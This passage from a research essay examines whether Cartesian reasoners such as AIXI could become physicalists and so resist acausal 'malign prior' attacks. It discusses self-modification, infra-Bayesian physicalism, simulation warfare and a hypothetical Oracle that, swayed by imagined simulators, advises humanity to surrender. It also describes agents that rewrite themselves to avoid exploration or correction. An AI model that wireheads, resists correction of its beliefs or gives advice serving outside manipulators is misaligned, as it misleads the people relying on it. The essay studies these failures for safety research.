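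A bounded agent also can't run an exact copy of itself, because the copy would need as much computing time as the original and would have to run a copy of its own. The agent could run a shorter version instead, but that version would sometimes choose differently. If the agent searched a hypothetical universe for the shorter program, it might overlook the machine it was running on or find a simpler machine that only resembled it.

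A Cartesian agent learns physicalism by trusting a hypothesis that is itself a physicalist reasoner. Kosoy has also pointed out that this inner reasoner has to be computationally simpler than the agent that contains it, so it may predict everyday events less well than hypotheses that only track the agent's inputs. Ordinary updating would then lower the agent's confidence in it, even if it was right about the agent's place in the world.

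Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, suspect that a large number of possible environment states could penalise even an agent with short source code. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* explains that, in a model with no special structure, the time needed to find a good plan and the number of observations needed to learn the model both grow with the number of states. A hundred objects with ten possible states each have 10^100 possible combined states.

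A Cartesian hypothesis can leave out most of these, because it only has to describe whatever affects the agent's inputs. A physicalist hypothesis may also have to describe rooms the agent never enters. This would require much less computation if the agent could divide the world into parts and reason about each separately. Kosoy lists several mathematical languages that might make this possible, but the search for a suitable one is unfinished. Without one, an agent might be able to refer to itself in a hundred bits but still lack the time to reason about any world large enough to contain it.

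## The objection from self-modification

Suppose ordinary updating will never favour physicalism, but the reasoner has worked out the physicalist theory and can rewrite its own program. It could replace its Cartesian prior with a physicalist one. Whether it would do so depends on how it compares the two using the beliefs it already holds.

### Judging a new prior by the old one

Let P be the reasoner's present probabilities and Q the ones it is considering. One standard measure of accuracy is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the reasoner gave to what happened. In base 2, this is the negative of the reasoner's surprise in bits. A probability of 1 scores 0, and a probability of one half scores −1.

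The reasoner doesn't know what will happen, so it averages the score over the possible outcomes, weighting each outcome x by P(x). It expects to score the sum of P(x) log P(x) if it keeps P, and the sum of P(x) log Q(x) if it switches. The difference is what it expects to lose by switching:

KL(P‖Q) = the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outcomes x.

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, because the natural logarithm of a positive number t is at most t − 1. If we substitute Q(x)/P(x) for t, multiply by P(x) and sum over x, we find that the expected gain from switching is at most the sum of Q(x) minus the sum of P(x), which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. The divergence is zero only if P and Q give every outcome the same probability.

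Suppose a malign hypothesis predicts that the next observation will be 1, and the true hypothesis predicts 0. The reasoner now gives the malign hypothesis a probability of 0.9, while the physicalist theory would give it 0.2. The table shows a compromise at even odds.

| Score in bits | Keep P (0.9) | Adopt Q (0.2) | Even odds (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the malign hypothesis is right | −0.15 | −2.32 | −1 |
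| If the true hypothesis is right | −3.32 | −0.32 | −1 |
| Average, weighted by P | −0.47 | −2.12 | −1 |
| Average, weighted by Q | −2.69 | −0.72 | −1 |

The reasoner gives the true hypothesis a probability of only one in ten. It knows that Q would do 3 bits better if that hypothesis held, but it still expects to lose 1.65 bits overall by adopting Q. A reasoner who already held Q would expect to lose 1.97 bits by adopting P. Each reasoner therefore expects to do better by keeping the beliefs it starts with, whether or not they are Cartesian.

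The reasoner can still learn. Before it makes an observation, P implies that the reasoner's updated beliefs will on average score at least as well as its present ones. So a reasoner that uses P to judge changes to its beliefs approves of every change that comes from updating on evidence, but not of a change that evidence doesn't require.

Over a long sequence, the expected loss is the sum of the expected losses at each step. The malign and true hypotheses make the same predictions until the attackers lie, so a reasoner would expect its choice of odds between the two to cause no loss on any earlier prediction. All the expected loss from that choice falls on the decision the attackers care about.

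The loss need not be large. In the earlier worked example, the prior favoured the malign hypothesis by 2^100 to 1. A reasoner with that prior would expect to lose about 100 bits by reversing the odds but only about 1 bit by moving to even odds, because giving each hypothesis a probability of one half limits the loss to 1 bit. Another modest advantage, such as a faster method of calculation, could make up for a 1-bit loss.

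### What self-modifying agents preserve

Researchers have also studied self-modification in agents that pursue goals other than accuracy. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses a model similar to one that Orseau and Ring published in 2011. In the model, each action includes both something the agent does in the world and a choice of the program that will select its next action, so the agent can replace itself at every step.

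"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" compares three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent judges each future situation by the goals it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its present goals but assumes its present program will keep making its choices. A realistic agent also uses its present goals, but accounts for what a changed program would do.

In one example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that makes its utility function (the measure of how well it is doing) always return the maximum score. The hedonistic agent uses the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent to using it, because it doesn't realise that the change would affect its later moves. The realistic agent leaves its utility function alone, because a future self that gave every move the maximum score would win fewer games.

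Everitt and colleagues note that agents built with a dualistic worldview, in which their actions can never affect themselves, are typically ignorant of self-modification. Such a Cartesian reasoner might replace its prior by accident, but it would be as willing to damage the prior as to improve it. If it came to understand self-modification, it would become a realistic agent and start to protect its present standards.

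Everitt and colleagues' main theorem is that a realistic agent's later actions will be optimal by its original goals and beliefs, whatever program it switches to. It may, for example, accept faster code that makes the same choices. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent would not change its utility function if it modified itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues showed that their result holds even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

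The theorem covers changes to an agent's program or goals while its beliefs stay fixed, so applying it to changes of prior is a short inference. Suppose an agent with prior P could replace it with Q. The best plan under P has at least as much expected utility, calculated with P, as the best plan under Q. A realistic agent with a Cartesian prior therefore has no reason to install a physicalist prior that would make it act differently.

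Self-modification might even make an agent's mistaken picture of the world harder to correct. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers its expected utility. The agent would then have removed one of the habits most likely to expose its mistake.

An agent may also be unable to approve changes it would welcome. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, consider agents that rewrite themselves only after finding a proof in favour of the change. To trust a successor that relies on proofs, such an agent needs some assurance that what the successor proves is true. But a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the agent has trouble trusting a successor that reasons exactly as it does. They warn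 that a system with too much power to reason about itself becomes inconsistent and may approve obviously bad changes, while one with too little can't approve even obviously good ones.

### The successor a causal decision theorist would choose

Decision theory has a well-known case of an agent that rewrites itself but keeps part of the original fault. Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the action whose effects it expects to be best. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The agent's choice can't change what is already in the boxes, so an agent that follows causal decision theory takes both and usually gets $1,000.

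Arbital's *Son of CDT* considers what happens if this agent can write the code of a successor that will face the problem. Suppose the agent writes the code at 7 a.m., and the predictor, which is right 99 per cent of the time, examines the successor at 8 a.m. A successor that takes only the closed box can expect $990,000, and one that takes both can expect $11,000. Because the new code affects the prediction, causal decision theory itself recommends writing a successor that takes only the closed box.

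If the predictor examined the original agent at six and will make no further use of its code, the rewrite at seven cannot change the prediction. A successor that takes both boxes then gets $1,000 more, whatever is in the closed box. The original agent therefore writes a successor that takes only the closed box with the eight o'clock predictor but takes both boxes with the six o'clock one. The times matter only because they determine whether the prediction depends on the rewrite. The successor will also give in to some blackmailers who studied the original agent's code before the rewrite.

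A Cartesian reasoner would judge its successor in a similar way. It might write a successor that used physicalist methods in chemistry and engineering, where they gave the same answers as its own methods, perhaps faster. But it would want the successor to keep the same odds on simulators, because it believes those odds are correct. The successor could then seem like a physicalist in every ordinary test.

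The parallel is inexact in other respects. The causal decision theorist expects to gain almost a million dollars by changing, while the Cartesian reasoner expects no gain in accuracy from any change to its prior. Two decision theorists can also agree on every fact about the boxes and still disagree about which choice is rational, whereas a Cartesian and a physicalist disagree about the facts, so evidence could in principle settle some of their disputes.

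The cases are more alike if somebody rewards the reasoner for its beliefs. If a patron paid a million dollars to every reasoner with a physicalist prior, a Cartesian reasoner might install that prior for the money. But it would install an absurd prior for the same payment, and attackers who appeared able to reward it could make it an offer too.

Causal decision theory also bears on the proposal that a reasoner could remove the attackers' motive by adopting a policy of ignoring them. A reasoner that follows this theory would not count influence on attackers as a benefit of the policy if they had already made their prediction or had no causal contact with the reasoner. It might therefore decline to adopt the policy even if it understood why the policy would work.

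### Patches and improvised changes

Bensinger has an invented defender of AIXI propose several ways to repair a Cartesian agent from outside. One is to punish AIXI a little more each time it moves closer to a cliff. But AIXI would notice that the punishments come when a trainer's hand moves towards a button, so once the trainer had gone, it would have reason to test the edge.

The defender then suggests starting AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body is destroyed. Bensinger replies that this false belief would probably distort AIXI's other beliefs. He adds that AIXI might instead test the belief, find that the humans had put it in an unpleasant simulation for a while, and lose its fear of the cliff.

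Another proposal is to add a special symbol for death to the observations that AIXI can predict. But if AIXI has only ever seen 0s and 1s, a program that switches to printing the new symbol forever is longer than one that carries on as before. Bensinger compares predicting the death symbol to predicting that the next item in a series of numbers will be the word "pineapple".

These patches help only with dangers that AIXI's designers have recognised, and the designers could not recognise the attackers' lie in advance. Bensinger adds that AIXI can't simply defer to a better reasoner among its own programs, because it would first need a sound way to judge which program to trust.

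AIXI would do no better at patching itself. Bensinger's earlier post *Solomonoff Cartesianism* lists AIXI's failure to improve itself as a symptom of its Cartesian outlook. Because AIXI doesn't identify its hardware with its own mind, it can't see why better hardware would make it think better, or why taking that hardware apart for spare parts would be dangerous. Bensinger concludes that a Cartesian agent, or its programmers, would have to remove this outlook before the agent could make much progress on other improvements.

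But Bensinger also makes a point for the affirmative case. He thinks that if AIXI were building ordinary computable agents to work in its environment, it would soon learn not to build Cartesian ones. He writes that Cartesianism "isn't a plausible fixed-point property of self-improvement". AIXI wouldn't need to understand itself to learn this, because building a robot is an action like any other and AIXI can observe which robots break.

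This would give AIXI a reason to build robots that look after their hardware. But AIXI would still use its own prior to choose among designs. If it already believed in the simulators, a robot that ignored them would look defective to it. AIXI would remove the faults it could recognise and leave the rest, as the causal decision theorist would in building its successor.

In the discussion of these posts, Bensinger allowed that an agent might escape its Cartesian outlook through a largely automatic process of evolution that generated successors and kept the successful ones. Such a process doesn't need P's approval for each change. Yudkowsky mentioned Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb, and worried instead that such a system would modify itself completely ad hoc. Nobody could then specify any property that would stay the same, or reliably add one.

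So self-modification that seeks P's approval tends to preserve the fault, while self-modification that doesn't could produce almost any successor. Trials could guide an evolutionary process towards successors that avoid anvils, but not towards ones that reject a malign hypothesis, because successors that accept the hypothesis predict just as well in every trial before the attackers lie.

### Whether the change would come in time

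Even a reasoner that would eventually correct its prior has to do so before it makes its first irreversible decision that matters to the attackers. A limited reasoner can't believe in the simulators until it has worked out the argument for them, so it may have time to discover physicalism before it thinks of them.

The reasoner would expect to lose the least by changing at that point. If it gives simulators a probability of 1 per cent, it expects to lose only about 0.02 bits, on a single prediction that depends on whether they exist, by moving to a theory that gives them 0.1 per cent. Once it has accepted odds of 2^100 to 1 in their favour, it would expect to lose about 10 bits by moving to the same theory. But before it has thought of simulators, it has less reason to look for a fault in its prior. It would need some other motive to change early, such as its failure to explain its own origin.

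Self-replacement may itself be the irreversible decision. In Xu's version of the attack, the victim chooses which program to write and run next, and a reasoner deciding whether to become a physicalist faces the same kind of choice. It has to predict what each possible successor would do. If most of its weight is on a malign hypothesis, the attackers largely determine those predictions. They could make the physicalist successor appear to lead to disaster, or make a program that serves them appear to be the physicalist one.

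A careful reasoner might run the new program alongside the old one for a year before handing over control. This would expose ordinary mistakes, but attackers who knew about the trial could predict correctly until it ended. Keeping a copy of the old program would help only if the old program could detect that something had gone wrong and the reasoner could take back control before the successor did anything irreversible.

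A reasoner could do better by checking the new program's code without forecasting its results. It could prove, for instance, that the program never sends a certain signal. This gives the attackers fewer predictions to falsify, but such a proof doesn't settle whether the physicalist prior is the right one to install.

### Assumptions a defender can reject

The scoring argument assumes that the reasoner can calculate P and Q without using any time or computing power. A bounded reasoner can't, and may have to compare two rough methods. Suppose it has an hour to make a forecast, and its best approximation to P in that time scores 3 bits worse on average than P itself would. If it can calculate Q exactly within the hour, and expects to lose only 1.65 bits by using it, as in the earlier example, then by the standard of P it should switch to Q.

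This reply rejects the assumption of unlimited computation. It helps physicalism only if physicalist methods need less computation, and they may need more if they have to describe parts of the world that never affect the reasoner's inputs. A reasoner with limited computation also has less reason to trust its comparison. Kosoy points out in her interview with Filan that the usual Bayesian guarantees require the prior to contain a hypothesis that matches the environment, which is a problem for agents that try to modify themselves or build agents smarter than they are. *Embedded Agency* leaves open how a self-modifying agent could be sure that its changes are all helpful.

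A second reply is that a reasoner can use its own standards to find mistakes in its methods. Suppose it gives probability 0.6 to rain tomorrow and, through an oversight, 0.6 to no rain. Let the penalty for each number be the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't. Whatever the weather, the reasoner's total penalty is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and changing both numbers to 0.5 would reduce it to 0.50. The reasoner can see that this change is an improvement without first deciding how likely rain is.

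This objection denies that the reasoner starts with one fixed and consistent set of beliefs. Real reasoners surely don't, and their priors may also have gaps. A commenter on *Solomonoff Cartesianism* asks what an agent should do when it adds a new sensor. If its prior covers only the old inputs, it assigns no probability to the new readings, and it must somehow extend its beliefs before it can start scoring.

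But a Cartesian prior can be consistent, so repairing inconsistencies need not remove it. The defender has to find something in the reasoner's own standards that conflicts with the Cartesian outlook. One candidate is the rule that similar causes have similar effects. A reasoner that applied this rule to every machine except itself might regard the exception as a mistake once it noticed it. AIXI can't do this, but a general reasoner that can describe its own hardware might, if it gave the rule more authority than its prior odds.

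The last reply is that a reasoner need not judge Q by its expected score under P, and might judge it by its worst possible score instead. In the table, the worst score is −3.32 for P and −2.32 for Q, so by this test the reasoner should prefer Q. Infra-Bayesian agents use a related test. They find each action's lowest expected value across a set of probability distributions, then choose the action for which this value is highest. If the set contained every probability from 0.2 to 0.9 for the malign hypothesis, and the agent wanted a good logarithmic score, it would report 0.5.

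This works only if the reasoner already cares about the worst case, since P gives it no reason to start. Caring about scores is also risky in itself. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave four kinds of agent a device for altering their own inputs. The device undermined the goals of three of them, including one that sought to predict its inputs correctly. Such an agent can succeed by making its inputs easy to predict. The fourth agent, which sought knowledge, behaved as intended.

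The worst-case test also doesn't lead all the way to physicalism. A probability of 0.5 has a worst score of −1, which is better than that of either P or Q, so a reasoner that could choose any probability would choose 0.5. It would give up its near-certainty about the simulators, but it would still think there was an even chance that they control what it sees next.

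## Whether physicalist beliefs would stop the attack

If the reasoner gets past these objections and reasons as a physicalist, then according to premise 4 of the affirmative case, the attackers could no longer steer it. Infra-Bayesian physicalism describes in detail what such a reasoner would believe, but Kosoy and Appel make a rather weaker claim for it than premise 4.

### Which programs a universe runs

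A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs. The reasoner can't run every program, so it is uncertain about mathematics as well as the physical world. Kosoy and Appel call a complete list of outputs, one for each program, a computational universe. Three programs that each output 0 or 1 allow eight computational universes, only one of which is correct.

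The two halves of the belief are usually linked. If a calculator is multiplying two large numbers, the reasoner may not know the product or what the screen will show, but it expects them to match. The reasoner uses links like this to infer which programs the universe is running.

Formally, the hypothesis is a set of probability distributions over pairs of a computational universe and a physical state. Kosoy says a single distribution would not work, because the theory would then imply that more or less every universe runs every program. A reasoner that is certain of a program's output has no alternative output to compare it with, so it can't assess what difference the output makes.

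The bridge transform takes such a hypothesis and identifies which programs are running. The hypothesis covers pairs (y, x), where y is the computational universe and x is the physical state. The transform adds to each pair a set α of computational universes that the physical world does not distinguish from y. The physical world determines a program's output exactly when the program gives the same output in every member of α, and the universe is then running that program.

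An assignment of weights to the triples (y, α, x) has to pass two tests. First, it can give weight only to triples where y belongs to α. The second test applies to every rule that swaps computational universes for one another. If we apply the rule to y, delete the weight wherever the new y falls outside α, and then ignore α, the original hypothesis must allow what remains. In other words, changing the output of a program that the universe isn't running would leave the physical world looking the same.

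Suppose there is only one program, P, and the reasoner has no idea whether P outputs 0 or 1. A lamp shows red or green with probabilities that depend on P's output.

| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| If P outputs 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| If P outputs 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The weight on "red, and P is not running" must still be allowed after we swap one output for the other, so it can't exceed 0.4. By the same reasoning, the weight on "green, and P is not running" can't exceed 0.3, so the upper probability that P is not running is 0.7. Kosoy and Appel prove that for one program this is always 1 minus the total variation distance between the two rows. That distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the rows, which here is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3.

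A lamp would reproduce both rows of the table if it ignored P seven times in ten and displayed P's output the other three, with red for 0 and green for 1. When ignoring P, it would show red with probability 4/7. If the rows were identical, the universe might well not be running P, and if they had no colour in common, it would certainly be running P.

The reasoner locates itself by applying the same test to its own program, which takes a record of past observations and actions and outputs the next action.

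Kosoy adds a safeguard in her interview with Filan. Somebody might run the reasoner's program on a record of things that never happened, and a reasoner that took this possibility seriously could never trust its memory or learn anything. The reasoner therefore treats its output on a record as its own choice only if the universe has also run its program on every earlier stage of that record. It treats any other output as an external event.

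Attackers in another universe would have to simulate the reasoner from the beginning, which takes more computation than starting a minute before the important decision with a lifetime of false memories. They couldn't use the shorter simulation because the reasoner would not count what it did there as its own act. This safeguard is weaker if the original reasoner lives in the attackers' universe, because the original's own life then supplies the earlier stages.

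### What the attackers lose

A Cartesian reasoner favours the attackers because the true hypothesis needs a long bridge rule. A physicalist hypothesis needs no bridge rule. In the earlier worked example, the true universe would then take 400 bits to describe and the attackers' universe 450, before adding any bits for choosing a target.

Kosoy and Appel claim that acausal attacks on a physicalist are still possible, but that malign hypotheses are no longer overwhelmingly likely compared with the true one. They think this should allow a defence they call consensus. Their argument is informal, and they have not proved a bound on how often a physicalist reasoner would go wrong.

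In a defence of this kind, the reasoner keeps every hypothesis whose weight is above some minimum and acts only when they all agree. When they disagree, it stops and finds out the answer in some safe way. If the minimum is one in 1,000, there can be at most 1,000 hypotheses. If each makes definite predictions and one of them is true, every settled disagreement eliminates at least one false hypothesis, so the reasoner stops at most 999 times.

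A Cartesian reasoner can't use this method. If the odds against the true hypothesis are 2^100 to 1, the minimum probability has to be around 10^(−30), which could admit as many as 10^30 hypotheses. Some of them would conflict on almost everything, so the reasoner would never act. With a higher minimum, it would exclude the true hypothesis and follow the attackers. Removing the bridge rule would allow a workable minimum.

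The defence still requires a safe way to find out the answer, and it assumes that stopping does no harm. It also depends on how simple the attackers' universe is. Physicalism removes the advantage the bridge rule gave them, but attackers whose laws are 20 bits simpler than ours would still start with odds of about a million to one in their favour.

The theory has a partial answer to this. A simple universe that runs for long enough might run the reasoner on nearly every possible record. Everything would then happen whatever the reasoner did, so the hypothesis would have little influence on its choices. But this answer would not apply to attackers who ran the reasoner on only a few carefully chosen records.

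The attack could also return through the reasoner's goals. A reasoner that wants paperclips needs a rule for recognising them in the fields and particles that physics describes, and that rule is in effect a bridge rule. Attackers could arrange the simplest parts of their universe to look, under a short rule, like the world the reasoner cares about. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by having the reasoner care only about which programs are running and what they output. Such a reasoner would count a simulated paperclip as a paperclip, which many people would find hard to accept.

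### Would physicalists agree?

The Holy One and the milkmaid could share all their evidence about the world and still disagree about whether anyone was simulating it. Kosoy calls this a failure of Aumann agreement. Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same prior must assign the same probability to an event if each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Cartesian reasoners don't start with the same prior, because each defines its hypotheses from its own viewpoint.

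Physicalists have no privileged viewpoint, and Kosoy conjectures that those who live in the same universe would agree. If so, an adviser could not become convinced that it was in a simulation while the people it advised had good reason, from the same evidence, to think otherwise. Even if she is right, agreement would protect them less than true beliefs would, because all the inhabitants of a world could wrongly agree that they were probably simulated.

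It also isn't obvious that there is a fact for them to agree about. A hypothesis that takes some mathematical result for granted always implies that the physical world reflects that result, so the list of running programs looks like a report of what the reasoner already believes. Kosoy and Appel reply that the reasoner is part of the world. Once it has learnt the result, something physical does reflect it, and a second physicalist who knows this has to acknowledge it. They suggest building a formal theory on this idea, partly to rule out acausal attacks.

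How a reasoner became a physicalist also matters. If it did so by trusting a hypothesis that is itself a physicalist agent, that agent's goal would be something like making its own predictions as likely as possible. The agent might resist the attackers, but the reasoner would have handed its decisions to an agent with aims of its own. Kosoy says this may be "out of the frying pan and into the fire", but she has not worked out a detailed example.

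### The monotonicity principle

The lamp example shows only that the probability that P isn't running is at most 0.7. It could be as low as 0, because something too small for the hypothesis to describe might also depend on P. A description of the world in terms of tennis balls leaves out bacteria, and one in terms of quantum fields may leave out something smaller. The reasoner can therefore never be certain that a program isn't running, although it can be certain that one is.

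This restricts what the reasoner can want, because the reasoner judges each policy by the worst case its hypotheses allow. If it wanted a certain program not to run, the worst case would always be that the program was running anyway, and no action could improve on that. The theory therefore has a rule that running more programs never makes things worse, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle.

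For example, suppose a reasoner cares only about whether it is in a red room or a green one. Being run in neither room must be the worst outcome for it, or tied for worst, and being run in both must be the best, or tied for best, however much it dislikes green. In the version that Kosoy and Appel propose for selfish reasoners, how well the reasoner is doing depends only on its best-off copy.

People clearly have preferences that break this rule, and Kosoy considers this the strongest objection to the theory. She and Appel suggest four possible responses. People may not be perfect physicalists, since their ancestors had no need to be. A preference for death over torture may reflect some doubt that death is the end, because nobody has observed their own death. The rule may be correct, and people should accept it. Or the theory may be flawed.

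One simple repair is to assume that a program isn't running unless the hypothesis shows that it is. But then a more detailed description of the same world could contradict a less detailed one, and Kosoy and Appel expect this to make the reasoner worse at learning. They have since added a note that there seem to be interesting ways to avoid the principle, and a later, non-monotonic version of the theory doesn't use it.

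The principle protects a monotonic reasoner from threats to create miserable copies of it, because extra copies never make its situation worse. Attackers can still tempt it with happy copies. A non-monotonic reasoner could have preferences closer to human ones, but the threats would work on it.

### Simulations that really exist

The attackers discussed so far have mostly been hypothetical, and their influence has depended on the weight the reasoner's prior gives them. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Jessica Taylor considers what happens if they exist and act. She imagines people who want to know what a woman in a sealed room will say after thinking for a year. They build a predictor that reasons as part of the world, feed it a string of sensor data, and ask it to predict the next bits.

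Alien civilisations can guess what that string is likely to be. They build many similar predictors and feed each one the string, followed by a message that would help them take over the humans' system. If they guess well, most of the predictors in the universe that receive the string then receive the aliens' message. If there are 999 alien-built predictors for each human one, a predictor that assigns equal probability to being any of them will assign a probability of 99.9 per cent to the aliens' message coming next. Taylor calls this simulation warfare.

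Taylor's argument doesn't depend on program length, so removing bridge rules doesn't answer it. A test that detects simulations wouldn't help either. Taylor points out that the aliens have many galaxies to work with, so they could fill real planets with real people and use tiny machines to control what the woman in the room says. She calls these planets zoos.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism partly addresses this because the number of copies makes no difference under it, so 999 alien predictors matter no more than one. But one may be enough to cause trouble. If a universe runs the reasoner on both continuations of the string, the reasoner has both futures and must choose a policy with both in mind. A physicalist who counts copies would lack even the partial defence, and counting is a respectable view (the philosopher Adam Elga has a well-known argument for dividing one's belief equally among duplicates).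 The protection therefore depends on which kind of physicalist the reasoner becomes.

*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) describes a scenario in which the attack doesn't require a special prior either. Humanity has built an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. A neighbouring alien civilisation is demanding territory. The humans ask the Oracle how likely their President is to approve of their decision ten years later if they go to war, and how likely if they give in.

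By any ordinary calculation, the humans would win the war and the President would be pleased. But the Oracle reasons that it takes little compute to simulate only an Oracle and what it observes, for a short time at a moment like this, and that there could be millions of such simulations for each real case. It concludes that it is probably in one, and that whoever runs them most likely wants to influence real Oracles that reason this way.

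The Oracle next reasons that the simulators probably favour the neighbours, because the neighbours' values seem to be more common among civilisations than human values are. The simulators would then show the President disapproving after a war and approving after a surrender. The Oracle therefore predicts that surrender will please the President, and the humans give up their planets.

The simulators in this story could live in a universe much like ours and succeed by running many simulations. The Solomonoff prior matters only if the universe is infinite. There would then be infinitely many real Oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, and the Oracle would need to weight them to determine which were more common. Weighting them by description length brings back Christiano's version of the argument.

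Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, offer some support for Matolcsi's assumptions. They argue that if humanity is in a simulation, alien civilisations are more likely than our own descendants to be running it. They also conclude that simulations that need little computing power and centre on one person, and simulations of the origin of the first artificial general intelligence, are among the more likely kinds. Their reasoning is purely theoretical, so the numbers in the Oracle's calculation are still guesses.

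Several commenters on Matolcsi's essay doubted that anyone could work out what the simulators want, because for every simulator who favours surrender there might be another who favours war, and their influence would cancel out. Matolcsi answered that all simulators would want the victim to hand power to a machine that works out what simulators in general want and provides it. Cole Wyeth, the former sceptic who later wrote *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, objected that arguments of this kind are too informal to rely on. Matolcsi still thinks the ordinary case for being in a simulation is strong, but has little confidence in the Oracle's further steps.

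The story depends on the Oracle and the humans disagreeing. When a farmer on the border protests that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an Oracle, the Oracle agrees that this would be a good point if the farmer existed. If Kosoy's conjecture is right, physicalists would not disagree in this way. But Matolcsi thinks the attack would still work even if the Oracle assumed that all the humans existed. Simulating the whole Earth would still take few resources compared with the value of influencing a civilisation before it spreads through its universe.

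If the simulations exist in large numbers, the Oracle may be right to believe it is in one. A commenter on Taylor's essay makes this point about their own case. If they think it likely that aliens have made exact copies of them that are about to see something strange, they should take seriously the possibility of seeing something strange themselves. Better reasoning could remove a Cartesian reasoner's belief in the simulators, which came from a fault in its prior, but not a belief that the attackers have made true. Premise 4 is therefore false if the reasoner can resist the attack only by disbelieving in it.

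### Acting as though unsimulated

A reasoner might instead accept that it is probably simulated but act as if it weren't. Matolcsi defends this by arguing that decisions matter more in the real world. Suppose the reasoner puts the odds at 999 to 1 that it is in a simulation. If it is in the real world, resisting will save a million planets, and if it is in a simulation, obeying will earn it one planet. Resisting saves 1,000 planets on average and obeying earns slightly less than one, so it should resist.

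The attackers would have to offer a little over 1,000 planets in each simulation to change the reasoner's mind. With 999 simulations for every real case, that comes to a million planets, which is as much as they stood to gain. Running more simulations wouldn't help them, because it would raise the probability that the reasoner was simulated but also make them give the reward more often. Matolcsi regards an offer of that size as a fair deal and would let it influence a decision. On this view, the Oracle's designers made a mistake when they asked it for a probability, because they cared about the probability multiplied by the importance of the decision.

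This is the best defence so far, because it doesn't require the reasoner to know whether it is simulated. But attackers could still gain its cooperation if they found something that it valued highly and they could easily supply. A reasoner that cares only about which programs are running is an obvious target, because it would value simulated planets as much as real ones, and attackers with a lot of computing power could simulate many of them.

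The defence also needs a measure of importance, and Taylor is pessimistic about finding one. A designer who weighted predictors by their influence on the universe would have to know in advance which parts of the universe were worth influencing. If the designer got this wrong, the aliens could give their zoos control of some region that the measure overvalued. The commenter on her essay replied that a reasoner that has the right goals and cares about consequences doesn't need a separate measure, because it will give more weight to the cases where it can do more.

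That moves the problem to the reasoner's goals. A reasoner that knows what it wants can compare the stakes in the two cases, but one that has to learn its goals by watching a teacher can't yet. In a simulation, the attackers also control the teacher. Kosoy imagines them convincing the reasoner that what looks like a human is really a "muman", which pretends to be human but has the attackers' values. The commenter suggests that the reasoner could ignore the periods for which its hypotheses disagree about the teacher and learn only what the teacher wants in the meantime. It would then learn short-term goals, such as keeping certain options open, but not the teacher's final goals.

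Other reasoners can't use the defence at all. A pure predictor, such as the Oracle, has no stakes to compare. One commenter on Matolcsi's essay proposed giving such a machine the goal of accurately answering its makers in the real universe, so that it wouldn't care how well it did in simulations, but somebody would have to define "real" for it. The argument also fails for a selfish reasoner. If it is about to be switched off in a simulation, it doesn't care what happens to a million planets elsewhere. Matolcsi admits to having no good answer for such a reasoner, beyond doubting that this kind of selfishness makes sense.

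Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* describes a related approach that some reasoners may find more natural, in which you regard yourself as all your copies at once. The question of which copy you are then largely disappears, and you use ordinary prior probabilities to decide between hypotheses about the world. A reasoner that thinks this way chooses what all its copies will do, including the real ones, and can ask which choice has the best results overall. But it still needs a prior, and a Cartesian one would bring back the original problem.

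### Refusing the argument

A simpler policy is to avoid such arguments altogether. In a discussion with Kosoy, a commenter proposed giving a reasoner an aversion to rebuilding its whole picture of the world based on anthropic reasoning, by which he meant arguments from the fact of being one observer and not another. If the reasoner was drawn to such an argument for some other reason, perhaps while working on a problem in philosophy, it would stop and ask its supervisors what to do.

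The case for refusing to act on the long argument for the simulators is that any step in it could be wrong, and so could the assumption that thinking about other universes is a sensible way to decide anything. Someone who refuses to act on such arguments gives up very little in ordinary life. The reasoner also needs no theory of naturalised induction to follow this policy, and could follow it before anyone had worked out what was wrong with its prior.

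Kosoy replies that the argument might be much better than the commenter expects. She asks him to imagine that metacosmology explained the exact values of certain physical constants and no other theory could. A reasoner that refused to consider it would be rejecting the best available explanation of its evidence. She also thinks the stopping rule is hard to set. A reasoner that stops at every slight conflict will never do anything, but a Cartesian reasoner that ignores slight conflicts will ignore the true hypothesis, which by then has almost no weight.

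The policy is also hard to specify. A rule against believing in simulators needs a definition of a simulation that covers every form the hypothesis might take, including zoos. The broader rule against rebuilding one's picture of the world is easier to state, but it would also forbid a Cartesian reasoner from becoming a physicalist. One of the better reasons for that change is that physicalism can explain why the reasoner exists, which is also an anthropic argument. A reasoner could follow the rule safely only if it already had the right picture of the world or had supervisors who could tell it when to make an exception. The commenter himself thought the policy might be good enough for a machine somewhat more capable than people, but might not be for anything far beyond that.

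## What human reasoning shows

People are the only general reasoners known to have worked on naturalised induction, and a few have produced physicalist theories of it. People also rarely base their decisions on arguments about simulators. If people started with something like a Cartesian outlook and reasoned their way past it, other capable reasoners might do the same. Psychologists have studied whether people start with such an outlook, but they disagree.

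### Evidence that people are natural dualists

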